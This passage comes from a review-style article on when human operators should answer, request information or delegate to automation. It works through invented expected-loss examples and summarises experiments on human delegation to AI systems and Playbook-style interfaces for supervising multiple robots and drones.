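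### Putting a price on each button

Take some invented numbers for the vehicle screen. Sending the wrong vehicle costs 100 points and each second of delay costs 0.5, so

expected loss = 100 × (chance of being wrong) + 0.5 × (seconds used).

An operator who answers at once is right 70% of the time. The automation is right 85% of the time, and delegating to it takes no time. An operator who spends 6 seconds reading the charts is right 92% of the time.

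| Option | Loss from errors | Loss from delay | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Delegate | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Request information, then answer | 8 | 3 | 11 |

Requesting information is best at these prices. If a second cost more than about 1.17, delegating would be better.

A price per second suits a situation that gets steadily worse, such as a vehicle burning fuel while it waits. A deadline works differently, because a late answer suddenly costs a lot. Suppose that running out of time costs 50, on top of the 3 for the seconds already used, and that a request runs over with probability *q*. The expected loss of a request is then

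(1 − *q*) × 11 + *q* × 53 = 11 + 42*q*.

The expected loss from requesting information exceeds the 15 points for delegating once *q*, the chance of timing out on a request, is above about 9.5%. An operator who would time out on one request in ten should therefore delegate, even though reading the charts would make their answers much more accurate. Without a delegation button, the same operator should request information as long as *q* is below about 45%, because the only alternative is a hasty answer with an expected loss of 30 points.

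The timeout default also matters. If the system sends Plan A when time runs out, a late request is about as bad as delegating late (15 + 3 = 18). Requesting information is then the better choice as long as fewer than 57% of requests run past the deadline.

### What information is worth

The value of information is how much expected loss falls when the operator sees the information before deciding. Seeing the charts lowers expected loss from 30 points to 8 for an operator who would otherwise answer alone, a gain of 22, and from 15 to 8 for one who would otherwise delegate, a gain of 7. Both gains exceed the 3 points lost to the time the charts take. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) apply the same test to AI systems that consult experts for a fee, where a query is worthwhile only if it reduces expected loss by more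 than the fee.

Information is worth nothing if it could not change the decision. For example, an operator who will send vehicle 2 no matter what the charts show should not open them.

The value of asking also depends on what the operator can do after reading. Suppose one set of charts always leaves the operator 92% likely to be right. Another set leaves them 98% likely to be right on four missions in five and 68% on the rest, which also averages 92%. If the operator has to answer after reading, the total loss, including reading time, is 11 with either set. If they can still delegate, the second set is better because they can delegate the confusing fifth of missions. The error loss is then 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 15 = 4.6, and the total with reading time is 7.6.

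*Evidence Acquisition and Stopping via Lattice Distillation* (2026) gives the general formula. If *r* is the expected loss from answering now, *r*⁺ the loss from answering after seeing the information, and *τ* the cost of handing the case over, the value of the information is

*r* − E[*r*⁺] + E[(*r*⁺ − *τ*)₊] − (*r* − *τ*)₊,

where E means the average and₊ means the amount in brackets if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the uneven charts this is 30 − 8 + 3.4 − 15 = 10.4, and for the even ones it is 7. The example does assume that the automation is still right 85% of the time on missions that confuse the operator, which is generous.

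Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, applied the idea at NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston. If something went wrong while the Space Shuttle was firing its engines, flight engineers had to decide quickly whether to continue, stop or redirect fuel. Continuing with a faulty engine could destroy the Shuttle, and stopping too soon could force it to ditch in the ocean. The computers already held all the sensor readings, so the only drawback of displaying more was the time engineers spent reading them. Horvitz and Barry's measure compares the best action an engineer could take now with the best action after reading more. When acting now is better, the measure is negative and the screen should leave the extra readings out.

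This version assumes that the engineer will choose the best action given what is on the screen. For trainees, Horvitz and Barry replaced that assumption with a prediction of what the trainee would do. To make the prediction, they asked instructors to model the beliefs of people at different levels of training. They were using the simpler measure to highlight readings in a prototype, but had not yet validated it.

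Requesting information, unlike delegating, can also combine what the operator knows with what the machine knows. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a medical example in which the machine can use a patient's vital signs and an expert can find out the patient's history. No rule for choosing between the machine and the expert is right more than half the time, yet a model with both pieces of information is always right. This could happen if a treatment helped only patients with exactly one of two features, because neither feature alone would help predict who benefits.

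### How sure is sure enough?

An evidence threshold is how likely an answer must be to be right before it is worth acting on. If wrongly accepting Plan A is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the operator should accept the plan when it is more likely than not to be right. If wrongly accepting it is three times as bad, the operator should accept it only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

An option to decline adds another threshold. Chow (1957), who was designing machines to recognise characters, gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. The rule that now carries Chow's name is to answer only if the probability of the likeliest answer is above

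1 − (cost of declining ÷ cost of an error).

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a yes-or-no question where the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error. The best choice is to answer yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answer no when it is below 20%, and decline in between. With two possible answers, declining is never worthwhile if its penalty is at least half that of an error, since the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

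On the vehicle screen, delegating costs 15 and an error costs 100, so an operator choosing between delegating and answering alone should answer only when more than 85% sure. If the only alternative is requesting information, which costs 11, the cutoff is 89%. If a tight deadline gives requests a 20% chance of running over, their cost rises to 19.4 and the cutoff falls to about 81%. A hurried operator should therefore be more willing to answer without asking, but just as willing to delegate, because delegating takes no time. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), the cost of declining can vary from case to case, as it would if some charts loaded slowly.

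The rule is fairly easy to follow in a hurry because the operator only has to know which side of the cutoff they are on. If the cutoff is 80%, it makes no difference whether they are 88% or 96% sure. But they do have to be right about which side they are on. Chow assumed complete knowledge of the probabilities, which people usually lack in real problems, as *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) points out. Fumera and colleagues showed in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) that the rule is no longer the best one when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposed a separate cutoff for each possible answer. On our screen, an operator who feels 90% sure but is right only 75% of the time will answer alone and lose 25 points on average, instead of the 15 they would lose by delegating.

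Thresholds also change as time passes. Horvitz and Rutledge (1991), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe Protos, an experimental program for emergency medicine that decided when to stop calculating and recommend a treatment. To measure the harm of delay, they asked what risk of immediate, painless death a person would accept in exchange for being rid of the illness. A larger increase in that risk as treatment came later meant that the delay did more harm. Protos kept calculating only while the expected benefit of a better decision outweighed the harm of waiting, including the harm from the time spent on that comparison.

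In one example, Protos evaluated whether a patient had a life-threatening breathing problem that called for dangerous ventilation therapy. It stopped after 20 seconds and recommended against the therapy. When Horvitz and Rutledge made delay less harmful, it ran for 40 seconds and made the same recommendation. The therapy did less good the later it began, so the probability of serious illness needed to justify it rose while the program was calculating.

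The same reasoning applies when the machine has to decide whether to ask the person. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a program that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It did nothing at low probabilities, asked the user at middling ones, and opened the calendar at high ones. The threshold for acting could move in either direction when the user was busy. Failing to help a user who wants help does more harm when they are rushed, which lowers the threshold, but opening an unwanted calendar does more harm when they are concentrating on something else, which raises it.

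The form of the advice can also shift an operator's threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group had no AI. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation, alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The last group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation. The AI was right 70% of the time, and the researchers report no time limit.

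Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to decide that the theme was there. Benk and Miller measured this with *c*, the signal detection measure of response bias, which is positive for someone who leans towards "no". In their model, the baseline was 1.16, and the three groups with recommendations were 0.19 to 0.34 lower. The group that explored without a recommendation did not differ significantly from the group with no AI.

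Benk and Miller call this shift a hidden bias, but it may not have done harm here. Even the largest shift leaves an estimate of about 0.8, still a clear leaning towards "no", so recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is good depends on which mistake is worse. Participants with more relevant knowledge were better at telling whether the theme was present but were no less prone to the shift. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible, although the participants were lay people recruited online.

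The exploring group took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people who saw only a recommendation. At half a point per second, the extra time loses almost 10 points, with no detectable gain in accuracy. On a 12-second screen, operators would not have time to explore like that.

### Telling the clear cases from the rest

Our example has so far treated all missions alike. Suppose instead that three-quarters of them are clear, and the automation is right on 95% of these. On the other quarter it is right only 55% of the time, so its overall accuracy is still 85%. Requests still cost 11 on both kinds of mission.

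| Policy | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Delegate everything | 15 |
| Delegate a random 75%, request on the rest | 14 |
| Request on everything | 11 |
| Delegate the clear 75%, request on the rest | 6.5 |

The best policy has a loss of 5 on each clear mission and 11 on each of the others, for an average of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 11 = 6.5. Choosing the same options equally often, but on random missions, more than doubles the loss and is worse than never delegating. Having both options is worthwhile only if the operator can tell the clear missions from the others.

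The sorting doesn't have to be perfect. If the operator misjudges a share *e* of each kind of mission, the loss is 6.5 + 13*e*, which stays below 11 until *e* reaches about 35%. The next section examines whether people sort cases even this well in practice.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) has the system, rather than the operator, choose whether to use the AI's answer in each case or leave the decision to a person, who may or may not see the AI's assessment. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true, adjusted so that 70% of statements with a score of 0.7 are true. Let *V*(*x*) be the share of statements with that score that people classify correctly after seeing it. The AI alone would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. If *V*(*x*) is lower than that, the system should use the AI's answer.

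A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI after seeing its score, because they could always copy its answer. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) likewise finds that automation is never the best choice if people correctly combine the AI's information with their own. But if people treat overlapping information as independent, automation becomes the best choice once the AI is capable enough.

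To estimate *V*, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people each judge 30 statements from a database built from Wikipedia, with a score from GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and took an average of 47 seconds per statement. The researchers mention no time limit, so the results describe people who were not in a hurry.

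When GPT-4o gave a score of 0.5, people were right 62% of the time, while GPT-4o would have been right 50% of the time. When it gave a score below 0.33 or above 0.69, people would have done better by copying its answer. Agarwal and colleagues then tested several policies on a new group of participants. The times in the table below are averages over all statements, with those the system decided counted as zero.

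| Policy | Correct | Seconds of human time |
|---|---|---|
| People decide, without GPT-4o's score | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide, with its score | 72.3% | 45 |
| GPT-4o decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| GPT-4o decides when confident, people with its score decide the rest | 74.9% | 20 |
| GPT-4o decides when confident, people without its score decide the rest | 74.7% | 16 |

Dividing the statements between people and GPT-4o worked better than giving all of them to either one. When the system decided the cases it was confident about, showing people the score on the rest made no significant difference. When people decided everything, showing them one of three values worked as well as showing the exact score.

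Agarwal and colleagues rank these policies by accuracy and do not penalize time, although they note that their method can take effort into account. Our invented time penalties would change the ranking. Compared with letting GPT-4o decide everything, the most accurate policy avoids 1.6 points of errors but loses 10 points for the 20 seconds it uses. Involving people at all would be worthwhile only if the penalty were less than about 0.09 points per second. People under a deadline would take less than 16 or 20 seconds, but their accuracy would probably change too, and *V* comes from people who could take their time.

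People's confidence was also a poor guide. Of the statements participants rated definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have improved accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the weight people gave the AI's score would have added only 0.1 points. They contrast this with earlier research on professional radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but weren't overconfident.

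The August 2026 version of the paper replaces GPT-4o's scores with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model with web search. Sol alone classifies 86.4% of statements correctly. The best division of work between people and Sol should raise accuracy to 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o. Letting people decide every statement after seeing Sol's score should lower accuracy to 83.0%. These predictions use the original *V* and no new participants, so they assume that people respond to a given score in the same way whichever model produces it.

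### The cost of choosing

The calculations above assume that no other decisions are waiting. If three other missions are also losing half a point per second, a 6-second request delays all four and loses 12 points to delay instead of 3. The request's total loss is then 20 points, and delegating is better. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) accounts for waiting cases in its rule for passing cases from AI to people. Passing a case on is worthwhile only if the risk it avoids outweighs both the person's time and the delay from lengthening the queue, so the cutoff depends on how many cases are already waiting.

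However, a rule that adjusts to the operator's workload may not gain much. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) compared, in simulation, an optimal rule for referring tasks to a person with a simpler rule that referred the same number from every batch. The two rules performed almost equally well, though the gap could grow in settings where the best number of referrals varies more.

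Expected-loss models also tend to leave out the time an operator spends deciding which button to press. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* proves that adding the option of buying advice can never make an optimal decision-maker worse off, because all the earlier options remain. The proof doesn't count the time spent considering the new option, but an operator has to notice it on the screen and rule it out.

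In the example with clear and unclear missions, an operator who always tells the two apart saves 4.5 points compared with requesting information every time. At half a point per second, taking 9 seconds to judge which kind of mission it is would cancel that saving. An operator who misjudges one mission in five saves only 1.9 points, so requesting information every time is better if the judgement takes 4 seconds or more.

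## Do people hand the right decisions to the machine?

The delegation button in the last examples was useful only if the operator could tell which missions to delegate. Researchers have tested this skill by giving people a series of cases, each with a button that lets the AI decide. People usually press it before they see the AI's answer.

To use the button well, an operator has to estimate how likely they are to get this particular mission right, estimate the same for the machine, and compare the two. Knowing which of them is better on average isn't enough. Suppose that the operator and the machine would do as follows on 100 missions if each worked alone:

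| Who would send the better vehicle | Missions |
|---|---|
| Both | 60 |
| Only the machine | 25 |
| Only the operator | 10 |
| Neither | 5 |

The operator alone gets 70 missions right and the machine alone gets 85. An operator who always delegated the right missions would get 95. An operator who delegated a random half would get 77 or 78, which is better than working alone but worse than delegating everything.

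So even an operator who delegates carelessly can improve on their own score if the machine is better than they are. Beating the machine's score is much harder. Compared with the machine working alone, the combined score rises by one for each mission the operator keeps that only they would get right, and falls by one for each that only the machine would get right. In a random selection of missions, the losses outnumber the gains by five to two.

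### Knowing when you are likely to be wrong

*Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener et al., 2022) offers an influential explanation for poor delegation. In its experiments, people classified images and could pass individual images to an AI. They gained little from this option because they could not tell which images they were likely to get wrong, not because they disliked the AI. When the AI could instead pass images to people, the pair did better than either one alone.

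The reversed arrangement, in which the machine delegates to people, works only if the machine can judge its own accuracy. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, split each question into subtasks, answer each one and rate its confidence. People then handled some of the subtasks. On at least one set of questions, this beat both unassisted people and the AI alone. The model sent people 48.6% of the subtasks in a set of factual questions, where it could identify particular facts it was unsure of. On two tests that involved spotting deception, it sent them only 2.3% and 4.0%. The researchers link the model's high confidence and low rate of delegation on these tests to the arrangement's failure to detect deception.

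People can be good judges of themselves in a field they know well. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents, whose accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. The teams had felt sure of 632 of their 666 correct first answers. In 998 other cases, their first answer was wrong and an AI teammate had the right one, and they had felt unsure in 820 of these.

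On the remaining 178 occasions, teams were both sure and wrong. They failed to take up the AI's correct answer on 16.9% of these, compared with 1.1% when they were unsure. Teams did worst when one AI teammate agreed with their wrong answer and the other had the right one, keeping their wrong answer 20 times out of 31.

The teams still did better than either people or AI alone. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing one of the two AI answers at random would have scored 59.4%, and choosing a correct AI answer whenever either was right would have scored 77.6%. But this part of the game tested advice, since teams could read each AI's answer and explanation before deciding. An operator deciding whether to press a delegation button sees neither.

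### Handing over too little

In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*, Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) asked 611 people to play a farmer who predicts how much water two invented crops need. The amount depended on sunshine, temperature, wind and random variation. For the easy crop, the researchers told participants to concentrate on wind and ignore temperature. For the hard crop, participants had to work out the relationship from examples.

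Participants first saw 20 past rounds, including the AI's predictions and errors, and then practised on 10 more with feedback. In the 10 rounds that counted, they entered their own prediction for each crop and then chose whether to use it or the AI's prediction, which they couldn't see. They earned more the closer the chosen prediction was to the actual value.

In one version, the AI knew the correct formula for both crops, so its only errors came from the random variation. Almost everyone should have delegated every prediction. The last column below is a rough estimate that assumes people delegated their good and bad predictions equally often.

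| | People's average error | AI's average error | Share delegated | Estimated error of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy crop | 7.8 | 2.5 | 46% | 5.4 |
| Hard crop | 12.0 | 2.5 | 78% | 4.6 |

By this estimate, the person and AI together beat the person alone on both crops but did much worse than the AI alone. People got closer to the right answer on the crop they understood less, because they were more willing to let the AI decide.

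The experiment mainly tested choice independence, the principle that the AI's performance on one task should not affect whether people delegate an unrelated task. In another version, the AI was just as good on the easy crop but made large mistakes on the hard one. People who saw those mistakes also trusted the AI less on the easy crop, delegating only 35% of their easy predictions, down from 46%.

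The effect could also go the other way. The researchers reran every version with a different kind of random variation, which was absent in four rounds out of five and could be large in the fifth. People then delegated the hard crop more often when the AI was bad at the easy one (82%) than when it was good at both (71%), which the researchers had not expected. With small variation in every round, the same change in the AI made no significant difference. People who saw the AI struggle with the easy crop may have thought of it as a specialist in the hard one.

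The type of random variation also affected people's confidence in themselves. On the hard crop, they rated their own predictions 2.42 out of 5 when large surprises were rare and 2.08 when there was a little variation every time, even though their average error was larger when surprises were rare (13.8 compared with 12.0). People may overestimate their skill at a task that occasionally lets them be exactly right. They also seemed to delegate less when surprises were rare, although the difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to risk and skill with numbers.

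When the AI made mistakes on the easy crop, people whose predictions were better than the AI's delegated only 10% to 20% of the time, while people whose predictions were worse delegated about 55% of the time. On the hard crop, everyone delegated less when the AI made mistakes, no matter how poor their own predictions were. A simple rule of thumb seems to have helped people both do the task and judge how well they were doing it.

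### Handing over too much

Over-delegation is more likely when people can't tell good systems from bad ones. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) gave 330 people 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. For each decision, people could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and poor ones apparently 15%, the figure the researchers used to calculate payments. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were poor, and the researchers refreshed the pool after every decision so that nobody could stick with a good one.

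Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy score for each, which was helpful but imperfect, because a third of the poor systems also had a high score. From these figures we can work out how often a delegated decision would be right:

| Poor systems in the pool | Choosing any system at random | Choosing at random among those with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
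| 6 of 10 | 45.0% | 65.0% |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

The researchers assumed that people working alone would be right 55% of the time. People who saw only names should therefore have delegated when there were three poor systems and answered for themselves when there were six or nine. But they delegated too little when poor systems were rare and too much when poor systems were common. They learned only slightly from the feedback after each decision.

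Accuracy scores did not change how often people delegated, but they helped people choose better systems to delegate to. This improvement was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. When nine of the ten systems were poor, though, people used the scores less effectively.

A final group also saw a data quality score, which together with accuracy identified the one good system among nine poor ones. They avoided the poor systems but delegated only about 58% of their decisions. If they were right 55% of the time on the rest, they would have got about 75% right overall, compared with 90% if they had delegated everything. Good information therefore prevented over-delegation, but people still delegated far too little. Spitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people who learned about the AI and the task before delegating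 got better results together with the AI.

People also carry beliefs about an AI from one type of task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used the same simulated AI for ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in varying orders. The AI was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. Each time, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

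The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, which gives the rational way to revise a belief. If *m* is the current belief that the AI will be right, *n* is the number of observations the starting belief is worth, and this is the *t*-th answer, the belief should change by

(*f* − *m*) / (*n* + *t*),

where *f* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone starts out believing that the AI is right 80% of the time, and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. If the AI gets the first question wrong, the belief should fall by 0.8 ÷ 10, or 8 points, to 72%. Participants typically moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which here would leave them at 76%.

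People also carried over part of their belief about the AI's accuracy from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher their belief was at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who moved on to the grammar questions after watching the AI do well with pictures would therefore tend to expect too much of it, and would be slow to correct this. People delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate, so they would probably delegate too much for the first few questions.

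The effect of self-confidence is less clear. Biswas and colleagues report in their abstract that more confident people delegated less than others with the same beliefs about the AI, but in their introduction they report no such effect. None of their five main hypotheses was about whether people and AI together are more accurate than either alone.

In the trivia tournament, the same teams showed both kinds of failure. In the other part of the game, a moderator read out a question whose clues got easier, and any human or AI player could interrupt to answer. A right answer earned 10 points, while a wrong interruption lost 5 and shut the team out of that question. Players could not check an AI teammate's answer before it was given, but between questions they could mute that teammate for the rest of the game. One AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question that began with a large-headed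 man in a top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

When they interrupted, AI players were wrong 29.4% of the time and human players 20.0%. Gor and colleagues estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them on. The teams achieved 79% of the gain available to someone who knew in advance how every question would go. They muted more on topics that were difficult for the AIs, such as music.

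However, only 9% of mutes came at the best moment. About 73% came too late, after the AI had probably lost the team points, and 18% came too early, by an average of almost 10 questions out of 20. The researchers conclude that over-reliance was more common but under-reliance was more severe. They also state that the average mute came 3.4 questions early, which is hard to reconcile with these figures, because the early mutes could only make the average less than two questions early.

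### Keeping control and avoiding blame

Some people delegate too little even though they know it costs them money. In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) let people make choices themselves or delegate them. People gave up money to keep choosing for themselves, whether they stood to gain or to lose. Overconfidence did not explain this, because the result held after the researchers accounted for how good people thought they were at choosing.

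If being in control is worth 5 points to the operator, this preference would lower their cutoff for answering alone in the vehicle example from 85% to 80% confidence. More information about the machine's accuracy would not remove this gap, though someone who pays the operator for accurate decisions would want to close it.

People may feel in charge without controlling the whole decision. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano et al., 2025), 21 chess players shared each turn with an AI. A player could choose which type of piece to move and let the AI choose the move, or the reverse. Many players felt that choosing the type of piece gave them more control. An operator might similarly accept delegation more readily if they could first rule out a route or a vehicle.

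Players tended to make weaker moves just after they switched roles. Switching may have distracted them, but they may also have switched when the position was already difficult, and the study can't distinguish between these explanations.

Surveys suggest that many people want a similar division of labour. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about everyday uses of AI agents, such as booking travel. In their written answers, people were often happy for the AI to do much of the work as long as they stayed involved, supervised it or had the final say. People who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less automation. These are opinions about hypothetical cases, in which the respondents had nothing to lose.

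In *Passing the Buck*, Steffel, Williams and Perrmann-Graham (2016) found that people were more likely to delegate a choice that would affect someone else than one that would affect themselves, especially when the options were unattractive. Participants delegated largely to avoid being responsible for a bad result.

People in those experiments delegated to other people, who can take the blame. Delegating to a machine may not protect people from blame as well, but it may help somewhat. The cadets and officers in the drone experiment felt slightly less responsible when they decided with an AI, even though they had not delegated the decision.

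If operators do delegate to machines to avoid blame, they will do so much more on some missions than on others. An operator who has to send one of two vehicles into danger is choosing between bad options on someone else's behalf, and so will be especially tempted to delegate, whether or not the machine is more likely to be right. The machine could easily be worse on such missions if they are unusual.

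### Delegating against the clock

The crop experiment, the experiment with ten systems and the one with grammar and travel questions had no reported deadline. The trivia players had to hurry because an opponent could answer first, but they decided between questions whether to mute an AI. These results are therefore about people who had time to think about delegating.

Delegation saves time only if people decide to delegate before doing the work. In the crop experiment, participants made their own prediction first, so delegating could not have saved them much time. In the experiment with ten systems, they could delegate straight away, but those who were given scores had to move the mouse over each system to see its scores. The session took an average of 25 minutes for 30 decisions and several questionnaires, so each decision took less than 50 seconds on average. An operator with 12 seconds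 would have time to check only a few of the ten systems.

A deadline also changes which decisions the operator should delegate. In the luggage experiment, people did better than the aid with 10 seconds per bag but not with 5. An operator who judges their own accuracy from unhurried training would therefore keep too many decisions under a deadline. If people revise their opinion of themselves as slowly as Biswas's participants revised their opinion of the AI, they could keep making this mistake for some time. No participant in these experiments went from unhurried training to a deadline.

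A feeling of not knowing may hold up better under time pressure than a careful estimate. When the trivia players felt unsure, they were usually right to. In the face-matching experiment, people who had only a brief look were also much more willing to switch to the system's answer when they had been guessing. An operator could delegate based on that feeling in a second or two. This wouldn't help when operators feel sure but are wrong, which may well happen more often when they are hurried.

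Operators could also make some of these decisions in advance. A mute button takes no time during a question, but it applies to every question that follows, so the operator can no longer choose case by case. Gor and colleagues recommend controls that depend on the topic or difficulty instead. In the example at the start of this section, suppose that 20 of the 100 missions involve rain, which the machine sometimes overlooks. Of the 10 missions that only the operator would get right, 8 are rainy, and so are 4 of the 25 that only the machine would get right. An operator who kept the rainy missions and delegated the rest would get 85 + 8 − 4 = 89 right. That is fewer than the 95 from perfect sorting, but more than either the operator or the machine would get right alone, and the operator only has to look for rain. The operator would still need enough time on the rainy missions to do better than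 the machine.

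## What happens when one operator delegates tasks across many vehicles or aircraft?

An operator who delegates one decision at a time has to think about every handover. That may be manageable with two vehicles, but someone supervising eight could spend most of a busy minute on handovers. Researchers have therefore built interfaces that let the operator delegate a whole job at once, such as searching a stretch of coast, while the automation works out which vehicle flies where.

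One well-known design is Playbook, which Christopher Miller of the company Smart Information Flow Technologies and Raja Parasuraman of George Mason University modelled on how people delegate work to one another. A supervisor can say a lot or very little about how to do a job, and a capable subordinate fills in the rest. The name comes from sport, where a coach calls a "play" that the team already knows and the players decide their own movements within it.

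Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes five ways to instruct a subordinate, which an operator can combine. The table gives an invented example of each for a coastal search.

| Kind of instruction | Example | What the automation has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Get pictures of the whole bay" | Reach the goal by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | "Fly a coastal search" | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
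| Constraint | "Stay out of the rain" | Avoid this if possible, or report that it can't |
| Stipulation | "Pass the lighthouse on the way" | Include this if possible, or report that it can't |
| Policy | "Finding people matters more than saving fuel" | Weigh its options by these priorities |

Delegating a goal gives the automation a different duty from delegating a plan. Suppose an operator wants pictures of a bay, but fog covers it. If the operator delegates the goal, the automation has to get the pictures somehow, perhaps by waiting for the fog to lift. If the operator delegates a plan, the automation only has to fly the route, even if every picture shows fog.

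Policies help under time pressure because the operator writes them beforehand. Miller describes a system that allocates capacity on a battlefield communications network by a commander's priorities. The commander might give requests for weather information an importance of 0.2, but 0.8 when the information is from a particular satellite, for a particular unit, and needed for a particular reconnaissance task. The software checks the most specific rules first and applies the first one that matches, so the commander does not have to decide on requests that arrive at a busy moment.

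### Calling a play

Miller's main example is a Playbook prototype for planning missions by uninhabited combat aircraft. Planning an "Airfield Denial" mission, an attack on an enemy airfield, goes like this:

1. The operator picks Airfield Denial from the three missions on offer.
2. They mark four points on a map: the target, the home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point.
3. They choose particular aircraft, or leave that to the planning software.
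4. If they want more control, they open parts of the mission and fill them in. The software has a template in which the aircraft fly in, attack and fly out. Opening the first part lets the operator choose, for example, whether the aircraft approach in formation or spread out.
5. They press "Finish Plan". The software fills in whatever is left, or reports that no plan will work, perhaps because the target is too far away for the aircraft's fuel.

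In one prototype, an operator can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with as few as five selections, or specify the mission almost down to individual movements. The prototype was for planning on the ground before a mission, so the five-selection figure is weak evidence of how quickly someone could redirect aircraft already in the air. Miller notes that the template begins with take-off, which makes no sense for a vehicle that is already circling, so the software has to account for what each vehicle is doing.

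Delegation involves other choices besides how much detail to give. In *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, Miller (2005) distinguishes the level of the task, the resources the automation may use, and its authority to act without checking. Authority ranges from full, where the automation need not report back, to none. Between these, it may act and then report, act unless the supervisor steps in (management by exception), act only after approval (management by consent), recommend a plan, or only comment on the supervisor's plan.

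The operator can set a different level of authority for each part of a play. Miller's example is a play called "Overfly target", which consists of getting an aircraft airborne, flying it to the target, taking photographs and finishing the flight. The operator might approve the choice of aircraft but let the automation fly the route without further approval.

Approvals can use up much of the time that a play saves. If an operator calls one play for eight vehicles and has to approve each of its four parts for each vehicle, the 32 requests take 2 minutes and 40 seconds at 5 seconds each. Approving the whole plan once would be much faster, but the operator would have more to check at once. Miller argues that delegation brings no benefit unless the supervisor hands over some authority. He also warns that a right to override does not guarantee that the supervisor can intervene in time.

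### Capturing the flag with eight robots

Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested a simple form of Playbook in three experiments. Participants commanded up to eight simulated robots in RoboFlag, a game of capture the flag against an opponent with the same number of robots. They directed the robots by calling plays, setting points for them to travel to, or both. The researchers mention no deadline for individual decisions, although the opponent gave players some reason to hurry.

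In the first experiment, players could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. The delegation interface helped them win more often and finish sooner. In the second experiment, players did best when they could use both plays and manual control, but they reported a slightly higher workload, probably because they also had to choose between the two ways of moving a robot.

The third experiment compared eight interfaces that differed in how high-level the commands could be and in whether players could assign a play to one robot or to several. Players did better with the flexible interfaces than with the restricted ones when they had four robots, but not when they had eight.

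One explanation is that players with eight robots no longer had time to choose among so many ways of commanding them. But the opponent also had eight robots, so players had twice as much to watch and respond to, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Either way, flexibility stopped helping in the busiest condition, where designers would most want it. The researchers also built a computer model of the operator's tasks and ran it many times with random variation. It reproduced the changes in workload between interfaces quite closely.

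### Plays with armed drones

*Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control*, by Fern, Draper and colleagues (2018), tested plays in a more detailed simulation and found smaller benefits. Six pairs of young men, all regular video game players, shared three or five drones for eight minutes at a time. One partner watched a building entrance in a city and the other a suburban road. They had to mark civilian vehicles, track military ones, attack any military vehicle on which a gun appeared, and answer chat messages. Individual decisions had no deadline, but events kept coming.

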